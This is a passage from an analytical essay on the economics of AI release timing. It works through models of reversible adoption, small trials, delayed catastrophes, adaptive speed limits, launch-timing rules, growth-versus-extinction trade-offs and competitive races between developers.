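Learning by waiting justifies delay only if adoption is irreversible. If it is reversible, an optimistic planner can use the technology while laboratory research continues, and stop if the results are bad. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule implies the same, since with *η* at zero a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better than the old. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but say that early adoption in a few sectors might be worthwhile if it helped society to learn.

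### What withdrawal is worth

Gans (2025), the version published under the same title, keeps the conclusion that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. To see roughly how much stronger, suppose that in the running example full use brings a benefit of 100 per period, it does damage of 100,000 per period if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts almost as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt if the chance of harm, *p*, is below 0.1%.

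If the planner can withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth 100 − 100,000*p* in the first period and about 100(1 − *p*) in the second, when the technology stays in use only if it is safe. The total is positive for any *p* up to about 0.2%. At 0.15%, for example, the planner loses 50 on average in the first period and gains almost 100 in the second, so a planner who would refuse a release for one period alone should accept this one.

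If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, the damage recurs in the second period. Immediate full adoption is then best only if the chance of danger is at most about 0.05%, the figure in the running example. Above that, the planner should start with partial adoption, falling to half at 0.1%, and above about 0.12% should not adopt at all. (The 2024 draft has algebraic errors in some of these formulas, so these figures come from re-solving its equations.) Being able to withdraw the technology raises the limit for immediate full adoption fourfold, from 0.05% to 0.2%.

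This advantage depends on harm arriving in stages. In Gans's model, a planner who discovers the harm after the first stage can withdraw the release and avoid the second. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, too, a sector that switches back stops suffering damage. If a catastrophe did all its damage at once, withdrawal would prevent none of it, so learning by releasing would no longer be a reason to release sooner.

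Gans mostly has milder harms in mind. He describes recent worries about jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity as similar to those raised by earlier information technology. His argument seems sound for harms like these, which build up slowly and which people can often repair. It applies poorly to the running example, in which a single event causes the whole loss.

### A release to 1% of users

In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. How much such an experiment reveals depends on how common the harm is.

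Suppose that ten million people will eventually use the model, and that the developer first offers it to 100,000 of them, chosen at random. If the model has an ordinary fault that affects one user in a thousand, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice, about 100 people in the trial will run into it. Even if only one in ten of them complains, the developer is almost certain to hear of the fault. If half of all such models have the fault, it would cause a loss of 40 at full scale, and the developer can repair it, then the trial prevents a loss of nearly 20 on average. Making the other 99% of users wait loses about 10, so the trial is worthwhile.

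Now suppose that a dangerous model has a flaw that exactly one of the ten million users would set off, causing the catastrophe. The trial has a 1% chance of including that person. If nothing happens, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

(0.0005 × 0.99) / (0.0005 × 0.99 + 0.9995) ≈ 0.0495%,

compared with 0.05% before. This is also what Gans's formula gives for a 1% release. The developer has gone from odds of one in 2,000 to one in 2,020, and could easily mistake a successful trial for much better news than that.

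Including the unlucky user in the trial wouldn't help either, because the developer would learn of the danger from the catastrophe itself. A bigger trial would be more likely to set off the catastrophe, and cancelling the full release afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

A trial can help if the damage grows in proportion to the number of users. Suppose again that a trial on a share *x* of users reveals the danger with probability *x*, and that the developer can then spare everyone else. In the running example, this saves 50*x*(1 − *x*) on average, while the delay for the remaining users reduces the value by 10(1 − *x*). The trial is worthwhile only if it covers more than 20% of users. The best one covers 60%, which is too large to be much of a trial, and raises the expected value from 50 to 58, compared with 75 for the laboratory test with a sensitivity of 80%.

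Small trials can reveal a rare danger if it has more common warning signs. If dangerous models often cause near misses and safe models rarely do, a count of near misses can serve as a test, with a sensitivity and a false alarm rate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a two-stage policy when testing is informative. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and an experiment in a sandbox (a controlled setting), then uses the results of any experiment to choose between public release and withdrawal. Gans notes that beta testing in an earlier version of their model yields information without real adoption. A tiny trial is enough if that is right, but it reveals almost nothing about a rare catastrophe if information comes only in proportion to use, as in Gans's own model.

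### A catastrophe that has already begun

The analysis so far assumes that a harmful release shows its harm in the period when it happens, but many harms take longer to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) distinguish the moment when someone triggers a catastrophe from the moment when it occurs. They give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, where warming may already have passed the point that leads to catastrophic melting without anyone being able to tell. They apply the distinction to pandemics and climate change, but a release can involve the same kind of delay. For example, someone might copy a dangerous capability in the first week and use it three years later.

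In their model, a planner raises or lowers the level of some activity. A catastrophe is triggered if the level passes an unknown threshold, and it occurs after a random delay. The planner sees only the occurrence. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet, the "legacy of the past". For a single past release with a chance *F* of having triggered one, and an average delay of *m* years, the legacy after *t* quiet years is

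*F*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *F* + *F*e^(−*t*/*m*)).

If *F* is 0.05% and the delay before the danger shows averages one month, six quiet months reduce the legacy to about 0.0001%, and the developer can reasonably stop worrying about that release. With the same *F* and an average delay of five years, the legacy is still 0.045% after six quiet months, 0.041% after a year, and 0.018% after five years. A developer that doesn't know how long the danger would take to show therefore can't tell whether a quiet period is strong or very weak evidence of safety.

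Repeated releases make an accident-free record even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, each with an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a catastrophe, and the average delay between trigger and catastrophe is again five years. Each release adds new risk before the risk from earlier ones has faded, so after many years without an accident, the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way settles at about 0.5%, ten times the risk from any single release. Liski and Salanié similarly argue that a rapid recent increase in emissions leaves a larger legacy of risk than an equal increase long ago.

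Earlier models of unknown thresholds left out the delay before society learns that it has crossed one, so any level reached without disaster was safe for good. A planner in those models has no reason to retreat from such a level, but a planner who faces a delay may have one.

### Why experiments may stop and resume

A planner who suspects that a catastrophe is on its way might cut back in order to limit the damage, or might carry on and enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié find that either can be right. Write *L* for the legacy, *D* for the damage if the catastrophe occurs, *D*′ for the extra damage from being at a slightly higher level when it occurs, and *h* for the chance that a slight increase triggers a new catastrophe. The expected cost of the increase is then proportional to

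(1 − *L*)*hD* + *LD*′.

The first term covers the case in which no catastrophe has been triggered yet, so the danger is triggering one. The second covers the case in which a catastrophe is already coming, so the concern is how much worse a higher level would make it. A larger legacy shifts weight from the first term to the second.

If cutting back would do little to reduce the damage (*D*′ is small), a larger legacy reduces the added harm from going further, so the planner should expand more. Liski and Salanié describe this as rational fatalism. If cutting back would reduce the damage a good deal, a larger legacy calls for more caution, and the best policy may be to retreat first and expand later. During the retreat, no new risks build up and the old ones fade. If no catastrophe occurs, the planner gradually becomes confident enough to return to the earlier level. If that level was low, the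 planner should eventually go beyond it and start experimenting again.

In the pandemic simulation, the planner begins with a complete lockdown in case the number of infections has already triggered a collapse of the health system. As weeks pass without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown and lets infections rise back to their initial level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the level at which infections settle. Resuming an activity after a pause without a catastrophe therefore doesn't imply that the pause was a mistake.

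For AI releases, much depends on whether the developer can still reduce the damage. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit it to fewer users while waiting for slow harms to appear. A developer that has published the weights can't, although it can still hold back its next model. On Liski and Salanié's analysis, a high chance that the damage is coming isn't enough to support the fatalistic argument that the danger is already out and further releases matter little. That argument needs evidence that restraint would not reduce the damage.

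### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, a regulator will learn partly by waiting and partly from use, and may not know in what proportion. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning together. Information grows with the scale of a technology and with time, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough.

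Their recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's scale in each period that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm pays no tax and chooses its own pace up to the ceiling, but can't expand beyond it. Bad news can stop the ceiling from rising but can't lower it, because in their model the technology's scale can't shrink.

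The paper's first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better result in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit. The second theorem assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. It says that, among schemes that protect society equally well in the worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence them.

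The "worst case" here is the worst over everything the firm might learn that the regulator doesn't know, including private test results and evidence the regulator will see only later. The stronger version of the theorem also allows for any preferences the firm might have, provided it is more willing than society to take risks, perhaps because it would keep much of the gain or bear little of the harm. The ceiling stops such a firm from going too far. If the firm chooses to stop below the ceiling, its private information must be bad enough to worry even a risk-taker, so society would want it to stop too.

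Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes the kind of learning that does the most harm when regulation is badly designed. The firm sees no disaster and slowly grows more confident, just fast enough to keep going, while a regulator with the same evidence would want to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and expect it wherever harms are rare and extreme. They quote the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe, and use weak optimism to question it. In their model, a firm that learns a little can do more damage than one that learns nothing, because the absence of bad news encourages it to continue. The 1% trial could have this effect on a developer whose current estimate of the danger is just above its private break-even probability, since a slightly lower estimate would be enough to make it release.

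The guarantee does not cover a wrong estimate of the probability of danger. In both papers, the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate, and the ceiling is calculated as if that estimate were correct. A regulator that starts from 0.005% when the evidence would support 0.5% will set the ceiling too high, however well the policy handles the firm's secrets. Errors of that size are plausible. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

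## What delay costs and what it buys

The second premise of the argument for holding back is that delay loses little of the release's benefit. In the running example, this premise is the assumption that a delay reduces a benefit of 100 by 10. The actual loss depends on how much the release would have helped people in the meantime and on whether the delay ever ends.

### The costs of waiting

The most obvious drawback of delay is that users miss the benefit while they wait. A few months matter little for a slightly better chatbot, but if the release would speed up the search for cures, more patients will die before the cures arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses this loss to argue for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) fairly soon, noting that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He prefers to compare developing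 such AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

A delay also prolongs any danger that the release would have reduced. The background hazard is the yearly chance of death or disaster from causes other than the release, and it counts against delay only to the extent that the release would lower it. A model that finds software flaws could help hospitals fix their systems before criminals break in, so delaying it leaves hospitals exposed for longer. The risk of nuclear war doesn't count against delaying an image generator, because releasing the generator wouldn't reduce that risk.

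A temporary delay can become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares a regulator to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the regulator thinks "not today". The people in charge and their successors may also be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting carries little personal risk for them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

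In the running example, waiting for a perfect test is worth 90 and releasing now is worth 50. Releasing now becomes the better choice if the chance that the delay never ends exceeds about 44%, or about a third with the test that has 80% sensitivity. If a safe release is instead worth 1,000 and the delay still costs 10, a 4% chance of a permanent halt is enough to cancel the advantage of a perfect test. The size of the benefit matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to the comparison when the delay was sure to end.

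Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, look pointless, and make people unwilling to pause later when it would help. It might produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress faster and riskier when it ends. He gives no probabilities, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for estimating how much harm it would do.

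### Mitigation without a test

Mitigation can justify a delay even if the developer learns nothing about how dangerous the model was. Suppose the developer in the running example uses the delay to halve the chance of danger to 0.025%, perhaps by training the model to refuse the worst requests. The developer then releases the model whatever happens, and the expected value is about 90 − 25 = 65, compared with 50 for releasing now. A test that caught half of all dangerous models and raised no false alarms would also give about 65.

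Mitigation and testing are worth about the same here only because few models are dangerous. If half of all models were dangerous, a perfect test would let the developer release the safe half and earn 45 on average. Mitigation that removed all the danger would let the developer release every model and earn 90.

Unlike testing, mitigation also reduces risk when a developer will launch regardless. A developer under heavy pressure to launch should therefore probably spend more of a delay on mitigation than its tests' error rates alone would suggest.

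### When to stop waiting

A developer can usually continue mitigation, so it needs a rule for when to stop. In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple rule for the launch of superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Write *δ* for the background hazard, here the yearly chance of a catastrophe that a successful launch would prevent from then on. Write *p*(*t*) for the chance that a launch at time *t* itself causes a catastrophe. Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well, which has probability

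e^(−*δt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at the rate *δ*. It raises the second factor at the proportional rate −*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)), where *p*′ is the rate of change of *p*. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks, so the best time to launch is when

−*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) = *δ*.

If safety work reduces the launch risk at a constant proportional rate *r*, then −*p*′ = *rp*, and the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to

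*p*\* = *δ*/(*δ* + *r*).

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces an initial launch risk of 10% at a rate of 10% a year, the developer should launch when the risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes 23 years. The overall chance of survival is 90% with an immediate launch, almost 97% with a launch after 23 years, and 95% with a launch after 50 years. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the acceptable launch risk rises to 9% and the wait falls to about one year. A government that fears for its own survival faces a larger background hazard than humanity does, so it would launch sooner than is best for everyone else.

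In the model, waiting forever is never the best choice, because a constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity and any chance of a successful launch is better than none. But in the running example, never releasing is safe and has a payoff of 0. Anyone who applies Binder's rule to an ordinary product is assuming that the product would end a danger to the whole world.

The same reasoning shows when to stop delaying in the running example. Suppose each year of delay causes a loss of 10, and mitigation reduces the danger at the rate *r*. Further delay reduces the expected loss by 100,000 × *rp* per year, so the developer should keep delaying until that amount falls to 10.

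| Time for mitigation to halve the danger | Best delay | Chance of danger at release | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | 0.05% | 50 |
| 2 years | 19 months | 0.029% | 55 |
| 1 year | 22 months | 0.014% | 68 |
| 3 months | 11 months | 0.004% | 87 |
| 1 month | 5 months | 0.001% | 94 |

If the danger takes more than about three and a half years to halve, the developer should release at once, because the losses from delay outweigh the gain in safety. If the danger halves every month, the safety work is soon done and the delay is short. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch and rates in between lead to the longest delays. A developer defending a long delay therefore needs to show not only that safety research is slow but also that it is still worth waiting for.

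### The case for people now alive

Bostrom starts with a single choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, mortality at that age implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

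(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be a third. If it also doubled the quality of those lives, the limit would be two thirds.

His timing model then lets the risk fall over time. Its rule is almost the same as Binder's, with

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. With safety improving at 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 19%. It was 1% in the first example of Binder's rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from what counts as background hazard. That example counts only the end of humanity, at 0.1% a year, and this one counts every ordinary death.

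If the initial risk is 50%, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait about nine years if it falls by 10% a year, and wait about seven months if it halves every month. Under the model, it is best never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because most of the gain lies centuries ahead. Better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of tractable problems. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

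One version of the model separates testing from mitigation. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and late if they don't, which does better on average than fixing a date in advance.

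### Objections to the 97% threshold

These calculations count only people who are alive now. Bostrom calls this approach "person-affecting", as opposed to an impersonal view that also counts everyone who might live later. Under it, each living person loses about 40 years of life if humanity goes extinct, and the absence of all later generations doesn't count as a loss. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and states that the paper alone doesn't support any particular policy.

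The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it lets the author answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He expects that hardly anyone would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticizes the paper for never mentioning consent, and would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a step.

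In online discussion of the paper, some other critics objected that a count of healthy life-years leaves out people's desire for their children to live happy lives and for the world not to end. They also said that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides on the operation without asking the patient. Others said that the choice of ethical view had settled the answer before the modelling began.

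Bostrom's paper argues that people's concern for their children may be roughly offset by their love for their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom told online critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view and is worth studying separately. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view.

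The reply is a fair defence of the exercise, but the critics are right that much depends on the choice of view. With the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk was 19% when every ordinary death counted as background hazard and 1% when only the end of humanity did. Estimating the danger of AI can't remove this difference, because it comes from a disagreement about whose lives count.

Another objection is that a failed launch might be worse than death, for instance if it left most people in permanent servitude. The 97% threshold assumes that failure is worth zero years. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall to about 49%, and if it were a hundred times worse than that, to just under 1%.

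Critics also asked why the main analysis says so little about other ways of extending life. He answered that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, though it has been slow so far. His models give the same result, because people who expected to live much longer anyway would lose less by waiting.

### How much extra wealth is worth

Besides longer life, advanced AI could bring economic growth, which economists discuss more often. The extra income has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. A catastrophe takes away everything a person already has, including the first and most valuable dollars.

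Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article the following year, asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

(yearly chance of extinction) × (value of a year of life) < (yearly growth),

with the value of a year of life expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, from $250,000 for a year of life and average consumption of around $40,000. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, society should stop when the value reaches 10.

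How soon that happens depends on γ, relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That takes 40 years, during which society accepts a total risk of one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all in either case, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

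Under his utility functions, the last two columns of the table give the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept for a permanent rise in consumption, if they would otherwise stay at today's level.

| γ | Total risk accepted in Jones's example | One-off risk for ten times the consumption | One-off risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 28% | anything short of certainty |
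| 2 | 4% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 2% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

With γ at 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, and today's average American is already most of the way to it. Such a person should therefore accept barely more risk for unlimited wealth than for ten times their current consumption. Poorer people have more to gain and could reasonably accept more risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that with realistic risk aversion, a planner who can't remove the risk of extinction may prefer to do without AI that could replace all human labour. The promised wealth can outweigh that risk only if welfare has no ceiling.

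Longer life is the main exception to this caution. Jones writes that a fall in mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern years of life, and its value doesn't decline the way the value of extra consumption does. This explains much of the gap between his figures and the 97% threshold. Bostrom does assume that extra years lose some value, but much more slowly. Under his medium setting, the threshold for giving up a certain 40 years for a chance at 1,400 falls only to about 93%. For a rich country, then, a delay that postpones only economic growth does less harm than the lost income suggests, but the same isn't true of a delay that postpones cures.

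Diminishing marginal utility does not favour every pause, however. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger cut. In the other cases, postponing growth lowered welfare by more than the added safety raised it. Surprisingly, those cases include the most cautious planners, probably because a cautious planner would run the AI only briefly anyway, which leaves little risk for a pause to reduce.

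### If nobody knows how well safety research works

All the timing rules so far require an estimate of how fast safety improves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without one. In his model, a laboratory divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

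The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far the laboratory advances, however long it takes. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. The value of a month's pause is therefore

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the fraction by which a month of research reduces later danger, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model running for a month. If research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds exposure. Gan also considers rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and so slow the laboratory down. When the safety research is useless, those rules raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

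His numerical scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month's pause is worth taking by a wide margin, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep running and little of the total risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

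This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. The best timing depends on whether safety research on weaker models carries over to stronger ones. Gan finds that if it carries over fully, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning. If half of the knowledge becomes useless along the way and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to start is month 9. Even then, waiting helps only slightly, since the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points and the immediate one by 45.

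The regulator in the scenario wants to guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both guarantees.

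He also constructs a policy that does keep them, provided productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed figure. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety. At the minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed figure, another version of the policy would also leave an 8% risk, but customers would lose only 4.1%.

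These numbers strongly favor delay, but they rest on judgments. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reproduce the group's guess of a 40% risk under regulation. Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Lowering the 75% doesn't change the productivity the regulator needs, because Gan scales the ceiling down with the risk. But the 0.57 and 0.69 are multiples of an assumed figure, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so a regulator today couldn't say whether the true productivity is above or below them.

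## When others can release too

Holding back a dangerous model keeps society's choice open only if nobody else releases an equivalent. Once a rival does, society faces the danger whatever the first developer decides, so the value of waiting depends on how likely a rival is to release one.

### A rival during the delay

Suppose that in the running example a rival has a chance *r* of releasing an equally dangerous model before the delay ends, with the same flaw if there is one. The developer still has a perfect test, but the test does not stop the rival. Ignoring any benefits of the rival's release, waiting is worth about

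90 − 50*r*,

because the rival's release brings back the expected loss of 50 that the test would have removed. Releasing now is still worth about 50, so waiting is better only while *r* is below about 80%. With the test that has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, waiting is worth about 75 − 40*r*, and the limit falls to about 64%.

Several rivals can push *r* to these levels even if each one is unlikely to release. If five independent rivals each have a 28% chance of releasing, *r* is about 80%. But a rival's safe model would give users some of the benefit they were waiting for. If it arrived halfway through the delay and were as useful as the delayed model, the limit would rise from 80% to about 89%.

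The calculation assumes that the rival's release does no further harm once the developer has released. That is reasonable if the two models share a flaw, since the catastrophe happens only once. If their flaws are unrelated, the rival adds an expected loss of 50*r* whether or not the developer waits. Releasing now is then worth about 50 − 50*r* and waiting about 90 − 50*r*, so waiting is better by 40 even if the rival is certain to release. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to release only if both releases would cause the same harm, or if releasing first would stop the rival from releasing.

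There is less reason to hurry when the rival's model is safer. If that model is half as likely to be dangerous, waiting is worth about 90 − 25*r*, which never falls below 65. If it is twice as likely to be dangerous, and an early release would keep that model off the market, waiting is better only if *r* is below 40%.

The developer could also share what it learns. If the rival would heed a warning with probability *s*, waiting is worth about 90 − 50*r*(1 − *s*). Waiting is then better whenever *s* is above 20%, even if the rival would otherwise be certain to release. But the warning has to arrive in time, and a detailed description of a dangerous capability may help someone misuse it.

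For open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that assessors should look at marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. Marginal risk can be small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on hands-on biological knowledge that could be misused. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Judging by those tests, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to keep this knowledge from people.

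Marginal risk is a poor guide when several developers are about to reach a dangerous capability together. Each can argue that its release adds little risk because the others will release anyway, so all of them may release something that each would have withheld alone. For example, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, when its chief scientist said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

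### A loss that falls on everyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that rivals may not become cautious even when the possible catastrophe is terrible. In his model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

Let *p* be the chance that the deployed system is dangerous, *V* the prize if it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the prize, and *I* the leader's cost of deploying. A catastrophe costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

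Leader: (1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

Follower: *S*(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*.

A player deciding whether to lead or follow looks at the difference between the two:

(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *I*.

The loss *pD* cancels out because a player suffers it whether leading or following. With a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the leader, a deployment cost of 10, a loss of 100,000 for each player, and a 0.5% chance of danger, leading is worth about −410 and following −500, so each player would rather lead. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe would change these values to about −910 and −1,000, but leading would still be better by about 90.

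Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)), which is about 10 here. But leading has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + *pD*)/((1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)),

or about 513. For any prize between 10 and 513, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone, so it widens the range. (The draft has the subtraction the wrong way round in this proof, but the conclusion is correct.) A planner who counted both players' losses would want a prize of at least about 1,015 before anyone deployed.

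For the same reason, Tan doubts that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race. The accident might convince everyone that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect the choice.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a liability that only the leader pays. If the leader owes a further 2*D* when its system proves dangerous, it deploys only when the prize is large enough to justify both players' losses. In the example, where the prize is 100, the liability would be 200,000. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and he thinks liability is more practical for disasters that society would survive.

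His practical version may be cheaper than he suggests. He wants the leader to deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Because the forfeit is certain, it can be much smaller than a liability that falls due in only 0.5% of cases. In the example, a forfeit of 1,000 has the same effect as the liability of 200,000, and about 90 is enough to deter this deployment. But if the players are sovereign states, as in Tan's model, it is hard to see who would hold the deposit or issue the certificate.

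The other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize, for example through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. The share needed to reach the planner's threshold is

*S*\* = *pD*/(*I* + 2*pD*),

which is 49.5% in the example. When the possible loss is large compared with the cost of deployment, the players have to split the prize almost equally. Losing the race then costs a player little, so neither has much reason to hurry. The difficulty is enforcement, since Tan expects the winner to dominate the loser completely, and a country in that position could ignore the treaty.

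### What the result depends on

Tan's result doesn't depend on the winner taking everything, although he emphasises that assumption. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, players would begin to race at a prize of about 20 instead of 10, while leading would have a positive expected value only above about 683. The result doesn't require equal losses either. A country that would lose 1,000 and one that would lose 100,000 each bear their own loss whether they lead or follow, so the loss cancels out when either country compares the two options.

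The result holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 0.05% chance of being dangerous and its rival's has a 0.5% chance. It then estimates that deploying first prevents an expected loss of 0.0045 × 100,000 = 450, several times the value of the prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may rush the most. If both developers believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. A developer that thought its rival was safer would have an equally strong reason to let the rival deploy first.

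The most questionable assumption is that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Tan compares leading only with following, arguing that the race is already under way. If the rival would also hold back, the developer would get 0 by waiting instead of −500, and deploying, with an expected payoff of −410, would be worse than waiting.

### When a large loss supports cooperation

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each hold back to a baseline pace or accelerate and neglect safety. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, each bears an expected loss of *c*.

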